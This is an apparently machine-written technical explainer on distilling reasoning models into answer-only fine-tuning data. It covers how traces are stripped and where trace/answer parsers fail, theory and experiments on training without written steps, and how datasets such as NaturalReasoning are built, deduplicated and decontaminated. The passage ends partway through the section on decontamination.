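# Instruction-tuning data made from reasoning models' answers with the reasoning removed

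## How a reasoning model's output becomes a training pair

A language model first learns only to continue text. In instruction tuning, developers then train it on many pairs of a request and a good response until it answers requests instead. People can write the responses, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often take them from a stronger model. Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation, in which the model that writes the answers is called the teacher and the model that learns from them is called the student.

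Many teachers are now reasoning models. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. In the trace, it tries an approach, checks it, drops it and tries another. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a common way of distilling such a teacher, which is to train the student on the traces. Data that includes the traces is called full-trace data. To make answer-only data, the dataset's builder deletes the trace (stripping) and keeps only the question and the answer.

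Developers usually remove the reasoning to make the student model cheaper to run, since a model that answers directly writes far fewer tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Some also want one model that can either reason or answer directly. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA paired roughly 10% of its prompts with outputs stripped of reasoning, so that the model could answer directly when a user switched reasoning off. It also stripped a random 10% of samples for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and 3% for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which would be about 210,000 of the latter's more than seven million fine-tuning samples. Sometimes the answers arrive already stripped because the teacher model's provider withholds the reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) notes of the teachers in its own experiments that "No provider gives us the real reasoning trace anyway".

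### Trace, answer part and short answer

Write $Q$ for the question. The teacher $M$ returns two pieces of text:

$$(T, A) = M(Q)$$

*Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses $T$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer part, which is everything the teacher writes after the trace. In most open models, a pair of think tags encloses the trace, so the answer part begins after the closing tag. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes the tokens before that tag as constant exploration, reflection and self-verification, and the tokens after it as the correct steps plus the final answer. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), a trace typically runs from defining the problem, through exploration, to settling the answer.

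The answer part contains the short answer, which is the bare result that a program can compare, such as a number or an option letter. *RFEval* (2026) describes a parser that separates the short answer from the rest of the answer part. The parser first takes out the text between the think tags, then looks for an explicit answer tag in what is left. If there is none, it falls back on patterns such as code blocks. The remaining text is explanatory prose.

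Descriptions differ on how much working the answer part contains. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* defines it as containing the correct steps. Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to put its thinking and its conclusive answer in separate tags, and found that the detailed explanation often stayed in the trace, leaving the answer part too terse. Both can be true, since the amount of working presumably varies with the prompt, the task and the teacher. "Trained on answers alone" therefore covers some quite different datasets, from those that show the student a compact derivation for every question to those that show little more than a letter such as "B".

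### The pipeline

*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for competitive programming problems. Its dataset keeps the reasoning traces, but someone building answer-only data follows the same steps and also deletes the traces.

The dataset's builders pooled questions from four public collections and removed exact duplicates, which left 28,904. They then decontaminated the set, which means removing training questions that match or closely resemble test questions. For each question, they found the most similar benchmark question by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in a model's numerical representation, with a threshold of 0.7. Two language models then judged whether the pairs really matched. The builders read the 90 suspicious cases themselves, found no paraphrases and kept every question. Filtering questions before sending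 them to the teacher model saves money, because the teacher doesn't generate answers to questions that will be discarded.

Then they sampled the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with some randomness and a limit of 16,000 tokens per output. They inserted the opening think tag to force a reasoning trace. The final Python set has 736,712 solutions, about 25 per question, so the same $Q$ appears many times with different $A$.

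The next step is to separate the reasoning trace from the answer and discard the trace. Software often does the separation. vLLM's documentation page *Reasoning Outputs* describes how vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns the trace in one field and the answer in another. The builder saves only the answer. Some published datasets are also already split. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* lists separate columns for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its solution in the OpenThoughts-114k dataset, so a builder can remove the reasoning by dropping a column.

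Most builders also check the answers with a verifier, which may be a program, a test suite or another model, and keep only those that pass. The verifier often compares the short answer with a reference answer from the source text or an existing dataset. In Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), about 900,000 of two million DeepSeek-R1 responses passed into the fine-tuning set. Builders can check the final result before or after removing the reasoning trace, because the check doesn't need it. Finally, they train a model on the remaining pairs.

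### Where the split goes wrong

Some outputs don't follow the expected format, and standard code handles them in different ways. The table compares the parsers for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 in an earlier release of vLLM with the sample code in Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| Teacher's output | R1 parser | GLM-4.5 parser | Qwen3 sample code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closing tag | All text becomes trace, answer is null | All text becomes answer | All text becomes answer |
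| Closing tag, no opening tag | Correct split | All text becomes answer | Correct split |
| Two closing tags | Cuts at the first | Cuts at the first | Cuts at the last |
| Nothing after the closing tag | Answer is null | Answer is null | Answer is an empty string |

The case in the first row does the most damage. When an output reaches its token limit before the reasoning ends, two of the three programs return the unfinished reasoning as the answer, so a builder who believes the reasoning has been removed trains on it. Returning all the text makes sense when thinking is switched off, because the model may then write no tags and its whole output is the answer. The R1 parser makes the opposite mistake and would label that answer as reasoning.

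Cut-off outputs are common enough to need filtering. Prime Intellect found that just under 5% of responses reached its 12,000-token limit, and most of these were wrong because the model had started repeating itself. A filter should discard any output that stopped because of length or lacks a closing tag. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) ensured that every training example contained a complete response within 16,384 tokens. Requiring the opening tag as well can be too strict, because DeepSeek-R1 no longer generates it, according to a comment in vLLM's code. The stricter test made sense for Ahmad and colleagues because they had inserted the opening tag.

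An empty answer, which occurs when generation stops right after the closing tag, is easier to catch. The builder only has to strip white space and reject any answer with no characters left.

A solution can also appear only in the trace, when the teacher works out a program or a proof while thinking and then closes with a sentence about it. The check for this depends on the task. Ahmad and colleagues required a code block in the text after the trace and parsed it for correct syntax. They also dropped the very few outputs with code inside the trace, though they did so to simplify evaluation. For mathematics, the builder can require a marked final result, and for questions that call for an explanation, a minimum length.

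Thinking can also continue past the closing tag. NVIDIA saw this in Nemotron Nano 2 when it capped the number of thinking tokens. With a low cap, the model wrote longer final answers to compensate and sometimes produced a second closing tag. Both effects disappeared after NVIDIA trained on examples with truncated traces. A builder who caps a teacher's thinking to save money can count closing tags and reject any output with more than one.

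Finding leftover reasoning that has no tag requires reading the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines it as process traces, draft analysis, self-correction or thinking markers in the final answer, and excludes concise, polished explanations. Language models apply this definition fairly well. On 2,500 responses labelled by people, one text-only judge was right in 98.7% of the cases it flagged and found 83% of the responses that contained leftover reasoning. An automatic filter would therefore delete few good answers but miss about one bad answer in six. The sample was deliberately rich in failures, so the 98.7% figure would probably be lower on ordinary data.

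The last fault is an answer that refers to deleted text, such as "as computed above", or "the second method is therefore better" when the pair contains no methods. Searching for such phrases catches the obvious cases. For the others, the builder can give a model only the question and answer and ask whether the answer refers to missing text.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) measures the valid reasoning rate, which is the share of outputs with a complete, non-empty trace that can be reliably separated from the final answer. The paper applies it to students during fine-tuning, but a builder could also compute it on the teacher's raw outputs before removing the reasoning, to summarize the mechanical faults in one number.

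### What the student learns to predict

The dataset $D$ now contains pairs $(Q, A)$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to predict each answer part token by token. If $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of $A$ and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(Q,A)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|A|} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid Q, a_{<t})$$

The student reads the question, but the sum runs over answer tokens only. Li and colleagues, for example, mask the loss on the question. For full-trace data the same loss has a second part, because the student must first predict $T$ from $Q$ and then $A$ from $Q$ and $T$ together. (If the student is itself a reasoning model, the builder also has to decide between options such as an empty think block and a loss mask where the trace would have been.)

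Deleting $T$ does not remove its influence on $A$. The teacher drew a trace first and then an answer that depended on it, so the answers in the file are draws from

$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_T p(T \mid Q)\, p(A \mid Q, T)$$

The sum runs over every trace the teacher might have written, each weighted by its probability. With enough data, the SFT loss is lowest when the student's distribution $p_\theta(A \mid Q)$ equals the distribution given by this sum. A verifier changes this target by setting the probability of rejected answers to zero and scaling up the rest.

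Reaching the answer without $T$ is difficult for the student. The teacher may have generated thousands of tokens in $T$, each of which could build on the ones before it. The student has to produce the first token of the answer from the question alone, in a single pass through its layers. It must therefore already have the results of the teacher's reasoning stored in its weights or compute them internally.

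Here the contents of the answer part matter. Suppose $A$ consists of a short derivation $D_A$ followed by the short answer $s$. Then

$$p(A \mid Q) = p(D_A \mid Q)\, p(s \mid Q, D_A)$$

and the student can do part of the work in writing, in $D_A$, before it commits to $s$. With a bare short answer it has no such room. Even a derivation helps only so far, because it contains the steps that worked. The choice of method, which may have taken the teacher three failed attempts, is already fixed in the first line.

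*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* concludes that the intermediate steps in a trace are often redundant. Its experiment removed segments of traces from a model's input and had the model write the answer again, without any training. The model could still read the remaining segments, and a trace settles on its answer in the closing segment. A student trained on answer-only data sees no part of the trace, so this result doesn't show that removing the whole trace does little harm.

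### Teachers with thinking switched off

Many models let the user turn reasoning off, so a builder can also get pairs without traces by having the teacher answer directly, which leaves nothing to strip. These pairs look the same in the data file as stripped ones, but they come from a different distribution because the teacher didn't produce a trace before answering.

A reasoning model can be much more accurate with thinking on than with it off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Qwen3-8B in both modes. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 63% with thinking on and 24% with thinking off. It scored 93% and 83% on MATH500, an easier set, and 59% and 48% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Dataset builders therefore have good reason to let the teacher model think and then remove the reasoning, rather than turn thinking off.

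Despite the name, thinking-off answers also often contain reasoning. In the same study, Qwen3-8B's thinking-off answers to MATH500 contained 646 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, contained none. A judge model found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of thinking-off outputs from three sizes of Qwen3. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which with thinking disabled wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. The paper also tested five models with strict instructions to return only the answer. About 40% of the responses complied, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, so the suppressed text had evidently helped the models answer correctly.

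A model may still reason in its answer when thinking is switched off. NVIDIA's documentation page *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* warns that the switch only changes the prompt template, and that a model may ignore it. Training can add to the problem. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the gains from reinforcement learning in no-think mode to thinking that moves into the answer.

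Answers generated with thinking on and with thinking off differ in style as well as accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang and colleagues compared the two modes on 2,415 image questions chosen because they provoke bad response patterns. The combined rate of leaked reasoning, repetition, contradiction and empty displays of analysis was higher with thinking off, by as much as 48.64 percentage points among leading models. Answers with thinking on had these faults too, so a dataset builder who removes the reasoning still needs the checks above.

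Some builders take direct answers from a separate model that does not reason. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) collected long responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and short ones from DeepSeek-V3-0324, discarded those that failed an automatic check, and kept about 600,000 of each. The short responses have the same form as other answer-only data, but there was no reasoning trace to remove.

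### An invented example

In this made-up example, a web page contains the passage "The village tank holds 18 cubic metres. The council's new pump delivers 2.5 litres per second, and the first filling took two hours." A question-writing model uses it to write a question that makes sense without the page: "A pump delivers 2.5 litres per second. How many hours does it need to fill an empty tank of 18 cubic metres?" The reference answer, taken from the passage, is 2 hours.

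The teacher's trace runs as follows:

> I need the volume in litres. 18 cubic metres is 1,800 litres. Dividing by 2.5 gives 720 seconds, which is 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours. That seems very quick for a tank this size. A box one metre on each side holds 1,000 litres, not 100. So the volume is 18,000 litres, and dividing by 2.5 gives 7,200 seconds, which is 2 hours.

The answer part follows the closing tag: "The tank holds 18,000 litres. At 2.5 litres per second, the pump needs 7,200 seconds, which is 2 hours." The short answer, 2 hours, matches the reference answer, so the verifier accepts it and the builder stores the question with the answer part.

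Suppose the teacher makes this slip in half of its traces and catches it in 60% of those. The formula for $p(A \mid Q)$ then gives the right result a probability of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. The verifier removes the 20% that are wrong, and every remaining pair gives the answer as 2 hours. A trace with no slip could have produced the same pair as the trace above.

The stripped pair no longer shows:

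- the wrong conversion, or that this question invites it;
- what gave the error away, namely that 12 minutes is very short for such a large tank;
- the fact that put it right, 1,000 litres to the cubic metre, since the answer part starts from 18,000 litres without explanation;
- the passage, and with it the evidence that two hours is correct;
- the attempts that ended at 0.2 hours.

A student model can still learn the conversion from many pairs like this one, because 18 cubic metres and 18,000 litres repeatedly appear together. But the pairs contain no examples of a model going back to check a doubtful result.

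## The 2024 experiment that trained models on answers without the steps

The idea of training on answers with the steps deleted is older than public reasoning models. Li and colleagues, who tried it with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, credit it to Yu, Xu and colleagues' *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). The terms in the title come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

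No reasoning models were public when the paper came out in July 2024, so the steps came from prompting an ordinary chat model to write intermediate text before its final output, sometimes over several calls. Llama-2-70B-chat was both the teacher and the student. The aim was to train it to produce directly the outputs it could otherwise reach only through prompting, which was slower and took more compute.

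Yu and colleagues started with questions that had no answers. They ran a prompting method on each question, kept only the final output, and dropped questions on which repeated outputs disagreed. They then fine-tuned the original model to produce the remaining outputs directly from the questions.

### Agreement as a filter

Without reference answers, the filter had to rely on agreement. For tasks with a short answer, the model answered each question $N$ times and a vote chose the training target:

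$$\hat{s}(Q) = \arg\max_{s}\ \#\{\, i \le N : s_i = s \,\}$$

Here $s_i$ is the short answer in the $i$-th sample. If no answer won the vote, Yu and colleagues discarded the question.

With many samples, the vote settles on the answer that the teacher gives most often. If a teacher gets a question right in 45% of its attempts and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will usually win. But if it misreads the question the same way in half of its attempts and gets it right in a third, the wrong answer will tend to win. Checking against a reference answer would catch this error.

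The other form of the filter changes the question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as reordering the options, and keeps the question only if the answer stays the same.

### Four prompting methods

In the first method, Rephrase and Respond, the model rewrites the question in more detail and then answers its own version. Yu and colleagues tested it on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model joins the last letters of two words, so "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". In the other, the model reads about people who do or don't flip a coin and says whether it is still heads up. The training sets had 200 letter puzzles and 20,000 coin puzzles before filtering, and the model sampled eight answers to each.

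System 2 Attention removes biased context by having the model rewrite the prompt without the user's opinions, then answer the rewritten version. The test used trivia questions, most of which included a misleading suggestion from the user. Free-form answers are hard to count, so the model was given 20 of its own answers and composed one that matched the majority. The training set had 6,668 questions.

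In Branch-Solve-Merge, a model judges which of two chatbot replies is better by listing up to five criteria, scoring the replies on each one separately and merging the scores into a verdict. Yu and colleagues ran it on 19,672 pairs of replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They judged each pair in both orders and kept it only if the same reply won twice. This removes verdicts that depend on position, though a judge choosing at random would still pick the same reply twice half the time.

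The fourth method was chain of thought, in which the model works through a problem step by step before answering. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a vote over ten samples selected the answer to each one.

The table gives accuracy, or agreement with human judges for the two Branch-Solve-Merge rows, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

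| Method and test | Direct answer, before training | With the prompting method | Direct answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, last letters | 30.0% (27.1) | 44.5% (41.5) | 98.0% (25.5) |
| Rephrase and Respond, coin flips | 56.1% (61.9) | 77.2% (112.4) | 75.7% (50.3) |
| System 2 Attention, biased questions | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, Open Assistant | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,117.8) | 58.4% (4) |
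| Branch-Solve-Merge, MT-bench | 28.1% (4) | 64.5% (2,063.1) | 72.4% (4) |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

In four of the six rows, the trained model beat the method it learned from. The vote helps explain this, because a majority answer is often better than a single sample. The filter accounted for only part of the gain. Without it, accuracy on last letters still rose from 30.0% to 87.5%, and accuracy on the biased trivia questions reached 78.6%.

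The judging results are the strongest. Judging took four tokens instead of more than 2,000, and the improvement carried over to MT-bench, a benchmark outside the training data. There, the trained model agreed with people more often than GPT-4 answering directly (68.1%) and slightly less often than GPT-4 using chain of thought (73.8%). The share of verdicts that changed when the replies swapped places fell from 80.9% to 9.1%.

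Yu and colleagues also compared two kinds of training target for the judge, one containing the method's closing explanation and its verdict, and the other only the verdict. On MT-bench, the judge trained on only the verdict did better in six of eight categories and about equally well in the other two.

The evidence on unbiased trivia questions is weaker. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.6% after training, but the test had only 50 such questions, so the gain is two or three more correct answers.

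### Why mathematics was different

Yu and colleagues say little about why chain of thought failed to transfer, except that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning. Their results suggest that the first three methods transferred because their intermediate text mostly clarifies what the task is and which parts of the prompt matter, and a model can learn this once for all questions of the same type. Adding the words "Flip means reverse" to the coin puzzle raised the untrained model's accuracy from 56.1% to 66.8%, so some of its errors came from misunderstanding the task. On the last-letter task, fine-tuning the model on its own direct answers, filtered by the same vote, gave 69.5% accuracy without any rephrasing.

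In a mathematics problem, the intermediate results differ for every question, so a student can't learn them once and reuse them. This fits a broader pattern that Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain-of-Thought Helps Mainly on Math and Symbolic Reasoning*. They reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains from written steps mainly in mathematics and logic.

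The coin puzzle may be only an apparent exception, although it involves logic and still transferred. The trained model wrote about 50 tokens to answer a yes-or-no question, so it may well have been working through the flips in its answer, which the four-token verdicts are too short to allow. If so, the puzzle doesn't show that the model had learned to do without steps.

The training data for mathematics was also poor. It contained 7,461 of the 7,473 questions in the GSM8K training split, so the vote had removed hardly anything, and only 56.81% of the targets were correct. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on an expanded set of 385,000 examples that GPT-4 had helped to generate. With answers alone, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 19.1% on GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 39.5%. Answer-only training on these problems can therefore do better than the 7.1% that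 Yu and colleagues measured. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.7% when its training data included the steps, so more and better data closed only part of the gap.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such failures. A transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so computation happens in sequence only from one layer to the next. A model with 80 layers therefore has 80 sequential stages in which to compute a token, however hard the question is. If it outputs an intermediate result, it can run through the whole stack again with that result as input.

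Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per stored number can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve these problems in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input. With $T$ written steps, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve.

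They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of these, such as repeatedly squaring a number, probably can't be done in parallel. On these three, models that wrote out steps needed only a few layers, while models that didn't needed many or failed altogether. The fourth task, modular addition, can be done in parallel. One layer was enough for its simplest case, deciding whether a count is odd or even. The coin puzzle is the same problem, so a model could in principle solve it without steps.

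Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much the number of steps matters. They let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. For an input of length $n$, their results are:

- With no steps, a transformer stays within TC⁰, which is AC⁰ with an added gate that takes a majority vote of its inputs.
- About $\log n$ steps add little, and the model still can't solve problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph.
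- A number of steps proportional to $n$ is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a limited memory.
- A polynomial number of steps gives exactly P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The results about what steps make possible use an idealized transformer. Its attention, the mechanism that combines information across positions, averages equally over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. A position can't attend to itself, and the normalization is slightly non-standard. The results about what remains impossible don't depend on these assumptions. Several of them depend on unproved conjectures, because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. With fixed precision, as in Li and Liu's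 theorem, the advantage of written steps doesn't depend on a conjecture, because computing a majority is provably outside AC⁰.

The theorems don't prove that the GSM8K experiment had to fail. They concern worst cases as inputs grow without limit, while most GSM8K problems need two to six steps and Llama-2-70B has dozens of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central open challenge is to connect such theorems to the behaviour of trained models.

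The theorems also describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), standard training failed to teach a transformer to multiply multi-digit numbers, but a transformer succeeded when it first trained with written steps that the researchers gradually removed. A transformer could therefore represent the solution, but standard training did not find it.

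The limit on models without steps applies to a student trained on answer-only data if it gives the short answer immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal count any tokens generated between the question and the final answer as steps, so a derivation in the answer part counts too.

Models often write reasoning steps even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for the final answer without any working. On the competition problems of MATH-500, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and most of these long replies contained reasoning. The long replies were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, accuracy was 17.7% when the researchers forced a short answer and 46.9% with chain of thought. So the models got most of the benefit of chain of thought without being asked to use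 it.

The habit is easy to suppress, however. On GSM8K, showing the models five example questions with answers but no steps cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. The drop came from the prompt rather than from training, but it suggests that the form of the training answers strongly influences whether a student model writes any steps.

### Training models to do without written steps since 2025

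Since 2025, researchers have made direct answers considerably better by using the steps during training and leaving them out afterwards. Wei and colleagues compared several such methods on GSM8K:

| Training method | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps and answers | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.7% |
| Answers alone | 19.1% | 28.8% | 39.5% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.1% | 19.0% | – |
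| Coconut | 36.6% | 33.2% | – |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| SIM-CoT | 44.8% | 56.1% | 64.1% |

Stepwise internalization gradually removes the written steps during training until the model answers without them. It helped GPT-2, but the larger Llama model performed worse with it than with training on answers alone.

The last three methods replace the written steps with latent vectors. The model feeds its internal state at the end of the text back in as if it were the next token. Coconut gradually replaces steps with vectors. CODI trains the model to match the internal states it has when it writes the steps out. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training that has to reconstruct each written step from its vector. These models still compute in sequence, since each vector requires another pass through the layers, but they use far fewer tokens. The 8B model used about 7 with SIM-CoT and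 27 with written steps.

Latent vectors can be unstable. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of vectors in Coconut to five, accuracy fell to 12.5% in the worst case. The vectors had become nearly identical and had lost the information about which operation to perform. SIM-CoT prevented this. On three other arithmetic tests, its 8B model averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.6% with written steps.

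Training on answers alone can also work if the problems are uniform enough. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), GPT-2 learned synthetic multi-step arithmetic with 100% accuracy and handled longer problems than it had been trained on, though the researchers think it did so through shortcuts. Most work on latent reasoning also uses small models. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 billion parameters as large-scale for this kind of study.

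All of these successes except the synthetic arithmetic required written steps during training. A builder who has deleted the traces, or never received them from the provider, can't use these methods on the missing steps. The student can learn only from working that is already in the answer.

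## NaturalReasoning: 2.8 million questions written from web documents

Most large public collections of reasoning questions cover only mathematics. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2.8 million questions that a language model wrote from web documents on mathematics, physics, computer science, economics, the social sciences and other subjects. Each question comes with a response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that produces no separate reasoning trace. Dataset builders can replace that response with one from a reasoning model, as Li and colleagues did for *NaturalThoughts*.

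Mistakes in the questions tend to persist, because stripping only removes text from the teacher's output and the verifier only checks the answer.

### How a web page becomes a question

The documents come from DCLM-baseline and FineMath, two public collections of web text for pretraining. A model reads each document and gives it points on four criteria:

- **Completeness:** a main question and enough clues to answer it, with an extra point if several people propose and correct answers.
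- **Complexity:** one point for graduate-level content, and another if skilled non-experts would still fail after searching the internet for 30 minutes.
- **Correctness:** from minus one for significant technical errors up to full marks for rigorous explanations.
- **Reasoning:** from minus one for none at all up to full marks for innovative, multi-step arguments.

Yuan and colleagues kept documents that showed a high degree of reasoning, such as those with full marks for complexity and reasoning. The model wrote an exam question from each one. The question had to be self-contained and unambiguous, and include as much of the document's detail and notation as possible.

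The model also checked whether the document contained a correct solution. If so, it extracted the main points and derived a reference answer from them. Otherwise it left the answer blank. This gave 81.68% of the questions a reference answer. It is a single word for 10.7% of all questions, two to nine words for 20.0%, and ten or more for 50.9%. So only about 31% of the questions have a reference short enough for a program to have much chance of checking a response against it. The longer references are often summaries of the document or clues to the answer, and checking a response against them takes another model.

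The selection is imperfect, since the paper's sample questions include two school algebra problems, a linear inequality and a question about a boat travelling upstream and downstream.

### Quality and difficulty

Three language models scored each question from 0 to 10 for solvability and completeness. A question counted as high quality if at least two of them gave it 7 or more. In NaturalReasoning, 93% of questions met that standard, compared with 79% in the best of four comparison datasets. Two human experts also rated 100 questions from each dataset. NaturalReasoning again had the highest average, 6.46, ahead of 5.92 for WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers extracted from web pages. If the experts used the same scale, their average for NaturalReasoning is below the 7 required for high quality, so the 93% is probably too high.

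Yuan and colleagues estimated difficulty from the length of a strong model's response, reasoning that harder questions usually need longer working. NaturalReasoning's median response was 434 words, the longest of the five datasets. But many of its questions ask for a discussion of several points, which lengthens the response without making the question harder.

Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, found that response length was a poor guide to which questions were useful for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 436,400 NaturalReasoning questions with the longest responses, and it averaged 56.69% across 14 benchmarks. A random selection of the same size gave 57.41%, and using all 1.08 million questions they had raised the average only to 57.44%.

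### Extracting questions from textbooks

A builder can also extract questions that a text already contains, as Fan and colleagues did for TextbookReasoning, a set of about 650,000 questions from 12,800 university-level books. They converted the books to text, cut them into chunks of 4,096 tokens and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extract questions with their answers under two standards. The strict standard required multi-step reasoning and a full solution in the book, while the loose one required only a complete question and answer.

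| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Extraction | 945,683 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 767,893 |
| Removal of defective pairs | 728,767 |
| Decontamination | 651,840 |

Extraction preserves more of the original text, and the answer comes from the same book as the question. But it works only where the text contains questions. More than 60% of the mathematics chunks did, compared with roughly 10% or less in other subjects.

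Many extracted questions also lacked necessary information or referred to other parts of the book, and many answers skipped important steps. Fan and colleagues therefore gave each question-answer pair and its source to DeepSeek-V3, which added the missing context and wrote out the reasoning. When they left out this refinement, the trained model's average score fell from 58.33% to 13.15%.

The questions alone can't explain a drop this large, since the refinement also rewrote the answers. A student model trained on short textbook answers presumably learns to give short answers, and Yu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment showed how badly a model can do at mathematics without written steps.

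In principle, writing a question from scratch avoids these limits, because any informative document can inspire one. But nobody has solved the new question before, so nobody has noticed if it makes no sense. NaturalReasoning's method is somewhere in between. Yuan and colleagues describe the questions as newly written, but they prompt the model to transform "the original question being discussed" into an exam question. When the document is a forum thread, the result may be little more than a tidied version of what somebody asked there.

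The two approaches performed about equally well as training data. In Fan and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, TextbookReasoning averaged 58.33% and NaturalReasoning 57.44%. TextbookReasoning was better at calculation-heavy science problems (44.06% against 40.78% on SciBench), while NaturalReasoning was better at chemistry and grade-school mathematics. Different models wrote the answers in the two datasets, which could easily account for the gap of less than one point between the averages.

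### Questions that must not mention their source

NVIDIA's method ties the questions less closely to the source documents. In *Graduate-Level Science Reasoning Data with NeMo Data Designer*, Corneil and Tramel describe making RQA, a dataset for training Nemotron 3 Nano. They selected about 14 million advanced science and engineering documents from a labelled web collection and cut random passages of under 4,096 characters from the long ones. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a reasoning model, then wrote a graduate-level question for each passage they used. The passage served "only as inspiration", and they instructed the model in the prompt not to refer to it.

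The same model then answered the question without seeing the passage. Corneil and Tramel wanted it to work through the problem from scratch, including dead ends and backtracking. They kept the resulting traces for pretraining, although they write that "Typically we discard the reasoning trace". Their software stores the traces in a separate column, so they are easy to remove.

This recipe makes answers harder to verify, because a passage that only inspired a question may not contain a reference answer. Corneil and Tramel describe no check on the answers. With RQA as 8% of the training mix, an 8-billion-parameter model still scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test (45.8%, compared with 43.39% for the usual mix), and on mathematics and coding. However, this was pretraining on full traces, so the gains may owe as much to the traces as to the questions.

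### Removing near-duplicates

If thousands of documents discuss the same problem, the model will write thousands of similar questions. Comparing 2.8 million questions directly would mean checking about 3.9 trillion pairs, so builders use a shortcut called MinHash. It estimates how much two questions overlap, treating each as a set of words, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

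This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The program applies a random hash function, which turns each word into a number, and keeps the smallest number for each question. The probability that two questions have the same smallest number equals $J(A,B)$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each question a short signature. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts similar signatures into the same groups, so the program compares only questions that share a group.

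Yuan and colleagues removed questions above a similarity of 0.55, and Fan and colleagues used 0.6. The pump question from the invented example shows what such a threshold catches. It has 22 different words and numbers. Changing only its two numbers leaves 20 shared items out of 24, a similarity of 0.83, so the program would remove the copy. Now take the paraphrase "Water enters an empty reservoir of 18 cubic metres at 2.5 litres a second. After how long is it full?" It shares 12 items out of 30, a similarity of 0.40, and stays in the dataset even though it is exactly the same problem. (Programs that compare short runs of words instead of single words would give lower figures in both cases.)

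### Hidden overlap with tests

Decontamination has the same difficulty with paraphrases, and the consequences are worse because a test question in the training data can inflate the student's score. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that shared a run of 13 words with the benchmarks MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro or the science part of MMLU. These made up 0.026% of the questions.

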